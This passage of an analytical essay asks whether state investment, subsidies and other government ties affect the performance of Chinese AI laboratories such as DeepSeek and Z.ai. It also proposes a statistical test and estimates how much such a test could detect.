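The companies in the study also differ greatly from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The average investment is about US$19 million per company, and DeepSeek raised roughly 800 times that in October 2026. Government funds are most useful in poorer provinces with few private investors, while the leading model developers are in cities such as Beijing and Hangzhou. The study identified AI companies by searching business registrations for terms such as "robotics" and "big data", so many of them probably don't train language models.

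### Do the best companies avoid state money?

Strong companies may be less willing to accept state investors. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) ran an experiment with private-equity and venture-capital firms in China. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they studied how 688 fund managers responded to profiles of hypothetical investors, some with government ties.

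SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, reports that the average firm disliked investors with government ties, and that the best-performing firms disliked them most. Government-owned firms did not. The main reason for the dislike seems to have been fear of political interference in decisions, although managers also saw benefits, such as faster regulatory approval. The dislike was weaker for money from local governments and in industries that the state dominates.

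These were investment firms, so AI founders may feel differently. But if founders have similar preferences, strong laboratories will tend to refuse state money and weaker ones will accept it. Laboratories with state investors would then perform worse on average even if the money did them no harm.

### Where does the state's support go?

Language models receive much less direct state support than chips do, which makes it harder to tell whether that support works. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, the national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 340 billion in its third. Model developers benefit mainly from a favourable environment, including a home market with few foreign competitors.

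The main direct subsidy for models is a voucher for computing power. Local governments typically cover 20 to 50% of a start-up's computing costs, and the most generous city, Shenzhen, offers up to 500 million yuan a year in total across all companies. A 50% voucher for DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have been worth about US$2.8 million, or 20 million yuan. That amount could matter to a small laboratory, but Shenzhen's annual voucher budget is less than 0.5% of what DeepSeek raised in October 2026.

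Public spending on computing power does not always produce useful capacity. MERICS reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources in China were unused. The government also wants an "independent and controllable" AI industry, and laboratories that depend on the state presumably find it harder to refuse Chinese chips. In 2025, Huawei's chips still crashed often and at random, and DeepSeek considered Huawei's most advanced AI chip inadequate for training.

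Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, describes a much more active state. Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argues that the party-state organises frontier research through what it calls the "new national system". The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs on a large scale. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's.

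Johnson supports this with policy documents. The national AI plan of 2017 already listed general-purpose AI models as a research target. In 2020, the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed BIGAI, a new institute for general AI. In August 2025, the central government published a plan for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

These documents are good evidence of what officials want, but weaker evidence that officials organised the work behind China's leading models. Johnson describes DeepSeek's R1 as the first Chinese model widely seen as a credible frontier breakthrough. On Johnson's timeline, Xi Jinping made no major intervention on AI between October 2018 and April 2025, three months after R1's release. BIGAI has not led any of the major rankings.

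Johnson also cites Shanda as an example of private investors following party priorities. The investment company hired a Tsinghua professor to build a rival to DeepSeek, but the hope of profit would explain that decision equally well. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success, which would be odd if the state had been directing the work closely.

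Johnson could still be right that the state matters a great deal for the country as a whole. Public universities and a protected market help every Chinese laboratory, and nationwide controls apply to all of them, so a comparison between laboratories cannot detect these effects. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that censorship harms Chinese research by restricting the flow of information, while surveillance supplies data that can improve AI. They expect the balance to depend on whether progress comes mainly from new ideas or from larger data sets. They compare China with democracies, so their argument gives no reason to expect Moonshot to perform better or worse than China Telecom.

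### What happened at the laboratories?

DeepSeek best fits the explanation that success attracts state ties, because it reached the Chinese frontier about 18 months before its first outside funding round. MERICS similarly concludes that private companies that take off with few state connections can often be the most disruptive.

After R1, DeepSeek faced official restrictions as well as receiving invitations to party meetings. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that authorities in Zhejiang province began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly had to give up their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. The ban on recruiters may have helped DeepSeek keep its researchers, but the travel limits may have made it harder to exchange ideas with colleagues abroad.

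DeepSeek's results after R1 are only weakly consistent with the idea that ties to the state hurt performance. The company lost the lead on Epoch AI's index in July 2025 and did not top a major Chinese ranking again until April 2026. However, Singer and Sheehan suggest that a shortage of advanced chips, which they link to US export controls, may have delayed R1's successor. DeepSeek's rivals were also improving quickly.

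Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led the open-weight rankings even though the company had several state investors and had been on the US Entity List for 17 months. This makes Z.ai the best counterexample to the strong claim that state ties prevent a laboratory from performing well. The US restrictions may still have slowed the company, since nobody knows how well it would have done without them.

State money may have helped Z.ai at a difficult time. Local government funds supplied most of the money it raised in December 2024. In the following quarter, venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50% lower than a year earlier, according to Singer and Sheehan. It is unclear whether Z.ai could have raised a similar amount from private investors. GLM-130B's earlier success may also have attracted the state investors.

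The weak ranking of state-linked laboratories is a clearer pattern, but it is less decisive than it looks. Nine private developers have led a major ranking. Suppose the field consists of the 15 companies that Gul names, 01.AI, and five state-linked laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory, China Telecom and China Mobile. If all 21 had been equally likely to lead, the chance that all nine leaders would be private is

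(16 × 15 × … × 8) / (21 × 20 × … × 13) ≈ 0.04

Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But Gul chose companies that already seemed competitive, which makes private developers look stronger. The calculation also can't separate the effect of state control from that of having other aims, such as scientific research.

An earlier official choice is a slightly better test because it predates the current generation of models. Cheng and Lim describe how the science ministry designated mostly private companies as "AI national champions". They cite a November 2017 newspaper report that named Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as members of a "national team". Only Alibaba of these three has led a major ranking since 2023, so official selection did not guarantee later success. However, officials could not have chosen DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which did not yet exist.

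### How would a direct test work?

None of these studies relates a laboratory's state ties to its models' performance after adjusting for compute. The two studies by Beraja and colleagues measure state ties, but they count software products rather than assess model performance. Mertens and colleagues measure compute efficiency but do not include state ties. Cheng and Lim say they do not aim to quantify outcomes.

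Researchers could combine these approaches by adding two terms to the equation that Mertens and colleagues used:

log-odds of score = constant + b × log10(compute) + period effect + type effect + g × tie + remainder

The type effect would compare private, state-linked and academic laboratories. The tie variable would be 1 if the laboratory had a particular tie, such as a state shareholder with voting rights, when it began training the model, and 0 otherwise. The compute factor for the tie would be 10^(g/b). If b were 0.789, as in the earlier study, a g of 0.24 would mean the tie doubled compute efficiency.

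Adding a separate effect for each laboratory would improve the test, because it would compare each laboratory with itself before and after it acquired a tie. But the equation could not then estimate the effect of organisation type, which is fixed for each laboratory. BAAI, for example, has always been state-linked, and Moonshot has always been private. Researchers would need a second version of the equation, without these effects, to compare types of organisation.

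They would also need to run the test with and without compute in the equation. A tie can change how much compute a laboratory has, and adjusting for compute hides that effect. Suppose officials persuade a laboratory to switch to chips that are one-fifth as fast, and it can't get more of them or train for longer. Its compute falls to a fifth, and a model that would have scored 60% scores

log-odds = 0.405 − 0.789 × log10(5) ≈ −0.15, which is a score of about 46%

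The laboratory's compute efficiency has not changed, so the adjusted test would show no harm, even though the model is much worse. The test would also show no benefit from a subsidy that bought more compute, because the subsidy would improve the model without improving efficiency.

### What could a dozen laboratories prove?

Only about a dozen Chinese laboratories have trained models close enough to the frontier to be useful in such a test. The compute factors of the ten developers in Mertens and colleagues' study ranged from 2.3 to 62. Measured in powers of ten, they have a standard deviation of about 0.46. If Chinese laboratories varied as much, and six had a tie while six did not, the average difference between the groups would be statistically distinguishable from zero only if it exceeded

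2.23 × 0.46 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 0.59 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3.9

The test could reliably detect the effect of a tie to the state only if the tie made laboratories almost four times as efficient, or as inefficient. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, a difference that large equals about nine months of shared progress. Some of the variation in the earlier study comes from errors in its estimates, so the true spread between laboratories may be smaller and the test could be more sensitive than this. But including several kinds of tie at once would weaken the test, because a dozen laboratories are too few to separate the effects of ownership, contracts and personnel.

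Missing compute figures would cause further errors. An 18-fold mistake like the one Mertens and colleagues seem to have made for DeepSeek-V3 would change the average of a six-laboratory group by a factor of 1.6. The missing figures are also unlikely to be random. Private companies keep some of their best models closed, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, so a test limited to models with published details would underestimate private laboratories.

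State-linked laboratories could also look more efficient than they are if they started from a private company's model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's own pre-training of Intern-S1 took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute, but this leaves out the compute Alibaba had already used to train the base model.

Reverse causation would remain a problem even with perfect compute figures. Recording a laboratory's state ties before a model's release does not rule it out, because investors may see internal test results months earlier. If a state fund bought shares in May because it had seen a strong unreleased model, the investment would appear to have caused that model's success in June.

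A better test would use ties that laboratories did not choose. For example, cities introduced compute vouchers at different times and in different amounts, so researchers could compare developers that were already based in a city before its vouchers began with similar developers elsewhere. They would need to run the same benchmarks on models from hundreds of developers, which the government's model registry could help identify. But most of those developers are far from the frontier, and a subsidy that helps them might make little difference to Moonshot or DeepSeek.
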